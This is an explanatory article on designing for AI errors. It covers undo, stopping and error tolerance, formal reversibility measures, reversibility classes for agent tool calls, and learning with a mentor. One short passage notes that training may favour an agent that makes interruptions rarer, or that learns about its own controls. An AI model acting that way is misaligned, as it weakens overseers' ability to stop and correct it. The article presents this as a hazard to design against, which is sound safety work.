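# Safety engineering for AI mistakes: undo mechanisms, pause buttons and designing for error

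## How engineers plan for failure, and what changes when the machine learns

Someone who deletes a draft by accident can usually restore it from the computer's bin, but someone who emails it to the wrong address can't undo the mistake, because a copy is now on another person's machine. Safety engineers plan for both kinds of error. They assume that people will slip and parts will break, so they design systems in which someone can undo an error, someone can stop the machine before the damage grows, or the error does little harm to begin with. In artificial intelligence (AI), these properties are called reversibility, interruptibility and tolerance of error. Engineers developed them for boilers, trains and text editors. They are harder to achieve in programs that learn, and in AI agents that delete files, move money and drive cars, because the effects of these systems extend beyond their own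 records and nobody has written down their behaviour in advance.

### Four strategies from older engineering

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Kush Varshney (2016) of IBM took four strategies that engineers already used and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. He defined safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effects on people are serious enough, so a wrong medical diagnosis qualifies but a badly compressed video does not. The possible outcomes have known probabilities under risk and unknown ones under uncertainty. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) gives roulette as an example of risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty, and holds that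 nearly all real decisions are more like the choice between parties.

Ordinary machine learning deals with risk alone. The training procedure looks for the model h with the smallest average loss over m examples:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and L measures how far the model's output is from y. A small average L is reassuring only if the examples resemble the cases the model will later be used on. In medicine, lending or criminal sentencing, people may not know whether they do. Varshney's four strategies are largely ways to deal with that uncertainty.

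Where they can, engineers begin with inherently safe design, which means leaving the hazard out instead of guarding against it. An airship without hydrogen, for example, needs no protection against hydrogen fires. In machine learning, the hazard is often a quirk of the training data that a complex model relies on but that is absent when the model is put to use. Varshney therefore recommends using only models simple enough for a person to read, and dropping input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. He accepts that this may reduce accuracy on familiar data. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

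Safety reserves are a familiar way to plan for failure. An engineer who builds a bridge with a safety factor of 2 designs it to bear twice the greatest load expected in practice. A reserve can also be a safety margin, which is a difference rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. Reserves partly allow for variation in loads and materials. Hansson points out that they also cover unknown ways of failing and mistakes in the engineer's own theory, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

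Let θ stand for whatever the designers do not know about the conditions of use. Write R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under condition θ, and B(θ) for the lowest expected loss any model could reach if θ were known. The designers then choose h to minimize the worst case, over all θ, of either the ratio R(h, θ) / B(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − B(θ). An invented example shows how the choice can change. Suppose a diagnostic program may go to a clinic with mostly young patients or to one with mostly old patients, and 90% of the training examples come from young patients.

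| | Error rate, young | Error rate, old | Average over training data | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2% | 10% | | | |
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 3.0 | 20 points |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 5.7% | 2.5 | 3 points |

Ordinary training selects model A, which has the lower average. Using either kind of reserve leads to model B, which does three percentage points worse among the young to avoid failing badly among the old. Varshney and Alemzadeh also treat fairness between groups as a safety factor, where the expected harm to a protected group should be at most, say, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. If the rate for others is 8%, the protected group's rate can be at most 10%.

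A safe-fail system remains safe when it stops doing its job. Varshney's engineering examples are the electrical fuse, the safety valve on a boiler, and the dead man's switch, which halts a train when the driver lets go. His machine-learning counterpart is the "reject option", in which a model with too little confidence in a case makes no prediction and leaves the case to a person. But it is hard to know when confidence is low. A classifier draws a boundary between categories such as healthy and sick, and cases close to the boundary usually trigger the reject option. That works where training examples are plentiful. In a region with no examples, the position of the boundary is close to arbitrary, so the prediction may be a guess even for a case far from it. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that handing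 over to a person takes time, which a system operating in milliseconds doesn't have. Such a system needs something like a dead man's switch, which brings the operation to a reasonable stop.

Procedural safeguards, the last of the four, are measures outside the machine's core workings, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings. For machine learning, Varshney suggests two. One is software that guides and warns the people who set up a learning system, since they are often not specialists and can do harm by choosing the wrong data or the wrong test. The other is open code and data, which let outsiders look for hazards. He notes that open code alone is of limited use, because the data shape the behaviour as much as the program does.

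Varshney took the fourfold list from Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), which collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them under these headings. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) cites a 1996 list with the headings inherent, passive, active and procedural. Hansson's own 2006 list had inherently safe design, safety factors, negative feedback (which includes the boiler valve and the dead man's handle) and chains of independent barriers, such as a ship that has both watertight compartments and lifeboats. The headings vary from author to author, which suggests that they are only a convenient way of sorting practices.

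Varshney's examples don't include undo, which makes sense because he says his discussion concerns predictions and outcomes based on them. A doctor can disregard a wrong prediction, and then there is nothing to reverse. Once a program acts by itself, somebody has to ask whether the act can be undone, and research on the errors people make when using computers is more useful for that question.

### Designing for error

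The psychologist Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. One man meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room. Computers were the most common source of what Norman called mode errors, in which a person performs an action that suits a different situation. In one experimental text editor, typing "edit" while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

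Two years later, Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) drew the practical conclusion that designers should reduce both the occurrence of errors and their effects. The second aim matters more here because it covers the errors that designers fail to prevent. In a later essay, Norman defended planning for such errors by citing Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988 after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. He argued that if electrical noise had corrupted the same signal, everyone would have blamed the designers for not protecting against it. Human error is at least as predictable as noise, so the designers should be held responsible for it too.

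Together with the British psychologist James Reason, Norman also separated slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right goal but executes it wrongly, while in a mistake the goal or plan is itself wrong, even if the person carries it out perfectly. As an example of a mistake, Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), a revision of his 1988 book, describes an airliner that had to make an emergency landing after someone computed the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms. The distinction matters because the same safeguard can work against one kind of error and fail against the other. A typist who hits the wrong key will be surprised to see a box with the question "Do you want to close this window?" and will notice the slip. Someone who means to close a window, but is wrong about which window it is, expects the box and clicks through without reading it.

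Norman regards the undo command as perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the damage from errors. In the book's section "Designing for Error", he asks designers to make actions reversible or else make the irreversible ones harder to perform, to check whether commands are sensible, and to make errors easy to discover. He admits that undoing sometimes works only immediately after the action, and mistakes can take a long time to come to light. He once drove his family for nearly two hours on the road to Las Vegas, explaining away the casino billboards, before noticing that he had missed the turn for a ski resort. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, made a related complaint that the design rules of 1983 and their 1986 update depend on people comparing results with a sound expectation, which they have when they make slips but often lack when they make mistakes. The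 objection seems right, and it applies to AI agents too, since an agent that has misread its task will also carry out the wrong plan competently.

Reversal meanwhile became a standard rule of interface design. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman first drew up his "golden rules" in 1985. In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues (2016) give the sixth as "Permit easy reversal of actions." They value reversal as much for helping people learn as for limiting damage, because people who know they can undo an error are less anxious and more willing to explore unfamiliar options. They add that an interface may let users reverse a single action or a whole group, such as the entry of a name and address.

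Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, extended the argument from human error to machines that act for people. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it reached the limit of what it could correct. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. Norman argued that the automation was capable enough to take over the work but could not handle every abnormality, and that it gave the crew too little feedback to step in. He was writing about equipment that followed fixed rules, and he concluded that design should assume errors will occur and allow for the worst situations.

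### The vocabulary of learning agents

An agent is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task. The state is the situation in which it chooses, an action is anything it can do there, and a policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. For a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the state might include its position and battery charge, and the actions might be to move, lift, put down or recharge. Roughly speaking, an action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly afterwards.

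Many agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods. The designers assign a number, called the reward, to what happens, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 point for each minute. A policy that delivers six parcels in 20 minutes scores 60 − 20 = 40. A hastier one that delivers five in 8 minutes scores 50 − 8 = 42, so training will favour it. If the hastier robot knocks over a shelf, its score stays at 42 unless the designers included a penalty for doing so.

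A language-model agent works differently on the surface. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and that is all it does by itself. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary software that recognises certain outputs as tool calls, which are requests to an outside program to do something such as search a folder, delete a file or send a message. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In the terms above, the tool calls are the agent's main actions, and the state includes the files and accounts they affect. This arrangement helps safety engineers because other software, or a person, can record, delay or refuse a tool call before it runs.

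### What a pump does not do

Established safety standards only partly suit machine-learning systems. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of car software in which about 40% of the usual software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. A learning agent differs from a pump or a press in three ways that matter most for undoing, stopping and tolerating errors.

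A learning agent encounters situations that its designers did not list. An engineer can write down the pressures a pump must withstand, but Mohseni and colleagues explain that it is generally not feasible to formally specify a learned model, because it learns its behaviour from training data. They also describe such models as fragile when conditions differ from those data.

Further training can change an AI agent's behaviour even in situations where nobody intended a change, so tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. A factory press that passed inspection in March, by contrast, will work the same way in June, apart from wear.

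The machine may also learn about its safeguards. Unlike a boiler with a safety valve, people adapt to protection. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once they had better brakes. If interruptions reduce a learning agent's reward, training may favour behaviour that makes interruptions rarer. A language-model agent may also come across a description of its own controls in the files it reads.

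## What it means for an action to be reversible

Whether an action is reversible depends on what counts as part of the state to be restored, which actions are available afterwards and how long the repair may take. Researchers in automated planning, where programs find sequences of actions that lead to a goal, have had to define these conditions formally because an irreversible action can make the goal unreachable.

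### Getting back to the earlier state

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) treats a state as the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action adds some facts to the set and deletes others. It is reversible if some sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan, restores the original set. Uniform reversibility is stricter and requires the same reverse plan to work in every state where the agent could have taken the action. Both properties depend on which states are considered, which may be every conceivable state or only those that can arise in one task.

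An invented example from an email program shows why the collection of states matters. One command marks a message as read, and another marks it as unread. If the message was unread, the second command undoes the first. If it was already read, the first command changes nothing, and "undoing" it leaves the message wrongly marked as unread. Marking a message as read is therefore uniformly reversible over the states in which the message is unread, but not over all states. If an agent marks 200 messages as read when 150 of them were read already, marking all 200 as unread would leave those 150 wrongly marked.

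An action cannot be undone from its result alone if different earlier states lead to that same result. Somebody has to record what distinguishes those states before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents working on shared data, in which every tool has a preparatory step for this purpose. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool saves a copy of the structure and the rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

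Whether an action is reversible also depends on which facts the designers include in the state. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of standard planning problems, discusses an agent that moves to another place and back. The agent's position is the same as before, but if the state also includes a list of the places it has visited, that list is now longer and no move will shorten it. The trip is therefore reversible only if the state leaves out the list. Most real software keeps a log of some kind, so undoing an action can restore the earlier state exactly only in the respects that somebody has decided to count.

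### Degrees of reversibility

When every action has a certain outcome, a reverse plan either exists or it doesn't. Chance makes the question one of degree. For reinforcement learning, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as

φ(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s at some time after taking a in s

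The action is reversible if φ(s, a) = 1 and irreversible if φ(s, a) = 0. φ_K(s, a) is the highest probability of returning within K steps, counting the action as the first step.

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a parcel aside on a shelf to reach the one behind it, and the parcel always slips off. It lands on a ledge 90% of the time, and falls to the floor and breaks the other 10%. If it lands on the ledge, the robot can try once per step to lift it back, using either of two grips. The careful grip works half the time and otherwise leaves the parcel on the ledge. The firm grip works 60% of the time and otherwise knocks the parcel to the floor.

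If there is time for only one attempt, the firm grip is better, and the chance of getting the parcel back on the shelf is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. With two attempts, the robot should try the careful grip first and use the firm one only if that fails. The chance is then 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 72%. For any number of attempts, the best policy is to use the firm grip only on the last one.

| Limit K, counting the push | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | None |
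|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to lift the parcel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Unlimited |
| Degree of reversibility | 54% | 72% | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

With no limit, the robot can repeat the careful grip until it works, so only the parcels that broke at the start are lost. These figures describe the best possible policy, which the robot may not follow. A robot that always uses the firm grip never does better than 54%, however long it has. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore also define a version of φ for one fixed policy.

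The choice of the limit K can change whether an action counts as reversible. The paper gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. One push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, because the player has to walk around the box and push it from other sides. With K = 10 the push has a degree of reversibility of 0, and with K = 20 it has a degree of 1. The degree therefore doesn't distinguish a slow repair from an impossible one when K is low, or from a quick one when K is high. Giving less weight to later returns to the original state would avoid the sharp cut-off, but the paper decides against this because someone would then have to choose how fast the weight falls.

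Planning researchers treat chance more strictly. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as weakly reversible if there is some way back to the starting state from each of its possible outcomes. An action is strongly reversible if some policy is sure to get back eventually, assuming that bad luck does not go on for ever. Pushing the parcel is not even weakly reversible, although its φ is 90%, because there is no way back from a broken parcel. Which measure is more useful depends on what the parcel contains.

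Canonaco and colleagues also replace the limit on steps with a budget, and call an action reversible within k if the repair costs at most k. In their example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. To undo an order and have the item back in the cart, the agent must cancel, search again and add the item again, at a cost of 3. Once the item has shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12. The cost can rise further if the item becomes unavailable just before it reaches the cart, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so although the agent will eventually succeed, the total cost has no upper limit. Adding an item to the cart, by contrast, never costs more than 1 to undo.

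They then examined 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. A restricted search found a policy guaranteed to undo 889 of them, but for 506 of these it found no policy with a limit on the cost. That proportion is weak evidence about planning problems in general, since 504 of the 506 came from a single benchmark. The distinction is still useful because a person who asks whether an agent can undo something usually wants to know how much the repair could cost.

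### Repairs that leave something behind

In real shopping, returning an item often means paying a nonrefundable fee. The purchase is then compensable, meaning a later action can offset its effects with some accepted loss. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the effects.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into four classes. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel for a fee. Settling a financial transaction is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of some data. The fourth class, "idempotent", covers actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. The name is confusing, because programmers use it for any action that has no further effect when repeated, including actions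 that change the world, such as switching a setting on.

The line between compensable and irreversible actions is much less clear than the line between actions that can be exactly undone and those that can't. Zhai and colleagues count sending an email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents that use ordinary software, similarly treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The disagreement is over whether a correction is good enough, not over what happens to the email, and the answer depends on who has to accept the correction. Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's new instructions, but not to the person who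 received the wrong email.

They also separate the agent's memory from the state of the world. A language-model agent's working memory is largely its context, the text the model receives as input, and software can always cut this text back to an earlier point. The world state includes the changes the agent has made outside its context, and only some of these can be undone. If the software cuts the context back to just before the agent sent a customer an invoice, the agent has no record of the invoice, but the customer still has it and may soon receive a second one. Notes the agent has saved to a file are also part of the world state, so cutting back the context doesn't remove them.

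Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive a principle about users who change their minds halfway through a task. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, somebody must bear the burden of compensating for it. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. The principle follows from the definitions in a few lines of proof, but it is useful because it points to the remedy. A better model can't unsend a message, but developers can add a cancellation function to a tool or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

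### The five Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, published 17 November 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for tool calls. It defines five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, and assigns them to 536 tools in a public registry. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example from the registry | Tools | Suggested policy |
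|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside | Reading from a database | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state | Saving a new version of a project | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, with an accepted result | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
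| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes selected for the next version | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Changing rows in a database | 115 | Never act without approval |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

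An agent that mistakenly changes a price in an online shop from £40 to £4 may be unable to undo the mistake. If the shop's software keeps no record of old prices, the agent may not know what to restore. If only a manager can raise prices, the agent can't restore the old price even when it knows what it was. If a customer has already bought the item for £4, restoring the price doesn't reverse that sale. An audit log, which many firms rely on after an error, solves only the first of these problems.

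Some labels may look odd at first, such as R4 for changing rows in a database, since people correct database entries every day. The label describes the tool in its broadest use, with no copy of the old values saved. In the tool tested, the change is final as soon as the call finishes, and a later rollback command has nothing to act on. When the experimenters saved the old values first, a second update restored them. Developers can therefore lower the tool's class to R1 if they make a copy before each call and confirm that the copy exists, but the class returns to R4 if the copying fails. They can't lower the class in this way for an action that discloses something to outsiders.

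As a precaution, a call with several effects gets the highest class that applies, and a call that the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4. But each class assumes that the tool works as requested, so a low class gives no protection against a faulty tool.

### Later changes

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the repairs behind the labels work by carrying out the actions on test files and databases and then trying to undo them. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a text file, and another writer sometimes changed it afterwards. The experimenters then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings.

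Restoring the whole saved file worked each time when nobody else had changed it. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph in the meantime, it brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four versions. A more careful method, which restores the file only if it has not changed since the agent's edit, did nothing in that case, so the mistake remained. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's edit, and it corrected the mistake and kept the colleague's paragraph in all four versions. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

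This result is a problem for the definitions of reversibility, which count a return to the earlier state as success. By that standard, erasing the colleague's work is a perfect undo, and the method that preserved it failed. An undo should instead recover the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. That state differs from the earlier one whenever other people have made changes in the meantime, as they usually have in a shared folder or company database.

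Git, a program that programmers use to store successive versions of a project, raised two further problems. Saving a version is called a commit, and the documented way to undo one is a "soft reset", which goes back one version and leaves the files as they are. Waghmare and Sufi had put commits in R1 because of this command, and it ordinarily restored everything they measured. But a commit can also complete a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps small marker files that record what is being combined. The commit deletes them, and the soft reset did not bring them back in either of the two tests. The project's files looked right, but Git no longer had a record of the unfinished merge, so the next commit would be an ordinary one without the link to the second line of work.

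The other problem arose when a colleague made a commit after the agent's. Going back one version then removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. The command worked as described, but it could undo the agent's action only if that action was the latest one.

In the tests with SQLite, a widely used database program, an agent created a table and then removed it. For a plain table, this restored the earlier state. For a table with automatic numbering that never reuses a number, it left behind an extra, empty table called sqlite_sequence. According to SQLite's documentation, the program creates this table automatically to keep track of the largest number used so far. Hardly anyone would mind the leftover table, and R2 allows for such cases by accepting a small and known difference. Someone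 who insisted on exact restoration would have to say that creating the numbered table can't be reversed by removing it.

In another test, someone added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the row was lost. A check that compared only the original and final states would have reported complete success.

The measurements depended on what Waghmare and Sufi chose to count. For Git, they ignored the program's internal log of recent movements between versions and leftover data that no version refers to any more. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows but ignored the file's layout on disk. Those choices are sensible, since few users care about such details, but an investigator who needs to know what an agent did might care about the log more than anything else.

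### Disclosure

A message that an agent posts in public by mistake is easy to delete. Deleting it returns the page to its earlier state, and the agent usually has the authority to delete its own post. The only condition for reversibility that the post fails is that nobody outside has seen it. People who have read the message still know what it said, and some may have copied it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

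Programmers meet the same problem when they upload a password along with their code. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that the owner of a project can rewrite its history to remove the password from the central copy, but not from copies that other people have already downloaded. Rewriting can even draw attention to the password, because someone with an old copy can compare the two histories and see what the owner removed. Later changes also complicate the clean-up, since colleagues who keep working during it may lose their work, and one who uploads from an old copy can put the password back.

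GitHub advises the owner to revoke the password first, which may be enough to solve the problem. Everyone who saw it still knows it, but it no longer opens anything. This looks like compensation at a known cost, which would be R2, and suggests that putting every disclosure in R4 is too strict for secrets that someone can cancel. There is still a reason for the rule, because nobody may know whether an intruder used the password in the hour before the owner revoked it, and a leaked medical record can't be revoked.

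A rule about intended delivery also doesn't cover the notices that many programs send automatically when a file or task changes. Waghmare and Sufi disregard the notice and classify the change by whether someone can restore the file. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notice as a disclosure will assign a higher class. The choice affects many everyday actions.

### How far the label depends on assumptions

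The registry puts 115 of its 536 tools (21.5%) in the class whose actions no one can undo. The authors describe the labels as drafts, which they prepared and checked with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from all five classes and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, he gave 75 the same rating as the registry, 67 a higher one and six a lower one.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
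|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Agreement was high at both ends of the scale and poor in between. Of the 31 tools that the registry called exactly restorable, only one kept that label, and five moved all the way to R4. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether possible failures should count. These questions hardly arise for tools that only read data or permanently delete it, but they determine the label for all other tools, including most of those where a label would be useful.

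The 51% match rate understates agreement across the registry, because the review included every tool in R1 and R2, the two classes where agreement was worst, though they make up less than a tenth of the registry. Weighting each class by its real size raises the rate to about 74%. The review also wasn't independent. Sufi is one of the two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. At least one proposed rating was wrong because it didn't account for a search tool's ability to write its results to a file. The review therefore shows that the written definitions allow very different labels, even when applied by someone who helped write them, but not that half the registry is wrong.

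Labels from tool developers would not settle how reversible an action is either. The Model Context Protocol lets developers mark a tool with labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the class differed from the one in the registry. This is partly because the protocol has no label for compensation, so no tool could be classed as R2.

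Sometimes a tool can't be labeled simply reversible or irreversible. For example, whether a draft can be recovered after closing a browser tab depends on the page and the browser. In one test, reopening the tab in Chromium or Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but reopening it in Safari did not. Text in a richer editor, with bold type and lists, was lost in all three browsers. When the page saved each change in the browser's storage, the text survived in all three.

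Agents may act irreversibly much less often than their share of irreversible tools suggests. Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or are exactly undoable. By the registry's labels, 364 of the 536 tools qualify, a ratio of 0.68. They infer that at least 32% of the agent's actions will cause some unavoidable loss if they conflict with new instructions. But this holds only if the agent uses every tool about equally often, and real agents probably read far more than they delete. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still nearly 8,000 calls. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's model Claude judged the calls, and Anthropic didn't count compensable actions.

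### Reversibility and severity

A reversible action can do grave harm before anyone undoes it. Suppose an agent removes doctors' access to patient records in a hospital, and an administrator restores every permission an hour later. Restoring the permissions does not undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong drug during that hour. The action was irreversible if reversal means restoring the whole state of the world, including the patient, but by that standard almost no action would be reversible and the label would be useless. In practice, people apply the label to a limited part of the world, such as a file or a set of permissions, and harm can occur outside that part. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3 for every tool, however easy the technical repair, and say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity.

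It is more common for an action to be irreversible but do little harm, like sending a mistaken meeting reminder. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of its customers' tool calls from 1 to 10, automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and putting bug fixes into live web applications averaged 3.6. Yet a team can often undo a bug fix by reinstalling the previous version, while no one can unsend a reminder. An agent that needed permission only for irreversible actions would ask before sending the reminder but not before installing the fix.

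Some irreversible actions are desirable. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that irreversibility can remove a risk for good. For example, a firm destroys old customer records so that nobody can ever recover them. In Sokoban, a player sometimes has to push a box irreversibly against a wall because the target is there.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action on a single scale that combines reversibility and consequence, from reading data at the bottom to creating further agents at the top. Releasing a payment is in the ninth class because it is irreversible, and filing an official report is in the tenth because it also has legal effect. Creating another agent ranks above both because it multiplies what can go wrong, even though an operator may be able to shut the new agent down at once. A single scale is simpler for a bank to administer, but staff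 cannot tell from a high rank whether to prepare a way of undoing the action or to prevent it altogether.

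## Learning by trial and error when some errors are permanent

Definitions of reversibility assume that someone knows what each action does. A reinforcement learner usually starts without that knowledge and gains it by acting, so it often has to make an error before training can discourage that error. A program learning chess by playing against itself can safely lose a million games, but one learning to drive a car or manage a firm's only customer database may not get a second attempt.

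### How a small risk adds up

An irreparable error is a mistake that no later good performance can make up for, such as a fatal crash. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making one each time it acts, independently of its other actions. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one irreparable error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If engineers can make 95% of these errors repairable, for instance by keeping backups, the risk falls to 0.005% per action and about 5% over 1,000 actions.

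| Actions | Risk of an irreparable error at 0.1% per action | At 0.005% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The repairs let the agent take 20 times as many actions before it reaches the same total risk, but the total still grows with each action. Real errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that has misread its task may go wrong several times in a row. For the same average error rate, clustering makes error-free runs more likely, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors on average.

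Training may reduce the risk as the agent gains experience, but a falling average error rate is not enough, because the total number of irreparable errors can still grow. Suppose the expected number of such errors in the first T actions is 0.01 × √T. That gives one expected error in the first 10,000 actions and ten in the first million, even though the average rate has fallen by a factor of ten.

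### The recoverability assumption

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the gap between the reward it earned and the reward a reference policy would have earned. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Most algorithms achieve this by trying more or less every behaviour and settling on what works, since the losses from early errors become a negligible share of the total. This reasoning holds only if the learner can still earn as much after an error as before it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory relies on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly.

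Some guarantees hold only if an experimenter returns the learner to its starting state at regular intervals, as when one game ends and another begins. Others hold only if the learner can get from any state to any other, which is false as soon as a robot arm can push an object off the table and out of its reach. A less obvious way to set aside permanent errors is to compare the learner only with what a reference policy would do from the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a car that has crashed performs perfectly from then on, because no policy could earn any reward with a wrecked car. Alignment researchers make a related assumption when they study "low-stakes" settings, where no single decision can do serious lasting harm.

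Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a learner needs some such assumption. The learner starts with a choice of two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a high reward at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns a low one. It can leave neither.

Suppose each step in Heaven earns 1 point and each step in Hell earns 0, and imagine a second version of the problem in which the two actions are swapped. Nothing the learner observes before its first choice differs between the versions, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in one version and p in the other, and at least one of these is 50% or more. In that version it loses, on average, at least half of the T − 1 points available after the first step. This is true of any algorithm, because the learner can't tell which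 version it is in until after it has chosen.

Resets make the same problem easy. If an experimenter restarts the learner every 100 steps, the learner can try each action once and then keep to the better one, wasting only one run over 1,000 restarts.

Without resets, the learner needs another source of information. Some researchers give it a policy they already know to be safe or tell it in advance which actions cause disaster. Another option is to let it ask someone.

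### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a scan, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the chance, from 0 to 1, of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable error, including a serious medical mistake that harms one patient.

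Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's chance of avoiding disaster in all T steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to more than one input. The authors assume what they call local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

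|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here x and x′ are inputs, π(x) is the mentor's action for x, μ is the payoff, and L is a constant. If a doctor would order a biopsy for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ordering one for a 3.1 mm spot is probably about as safe.

That assumption is too weak on its own. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent queries the mentor on an ever smaller share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The agent can rule this out only by querying the mentor at a steady rate forever. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

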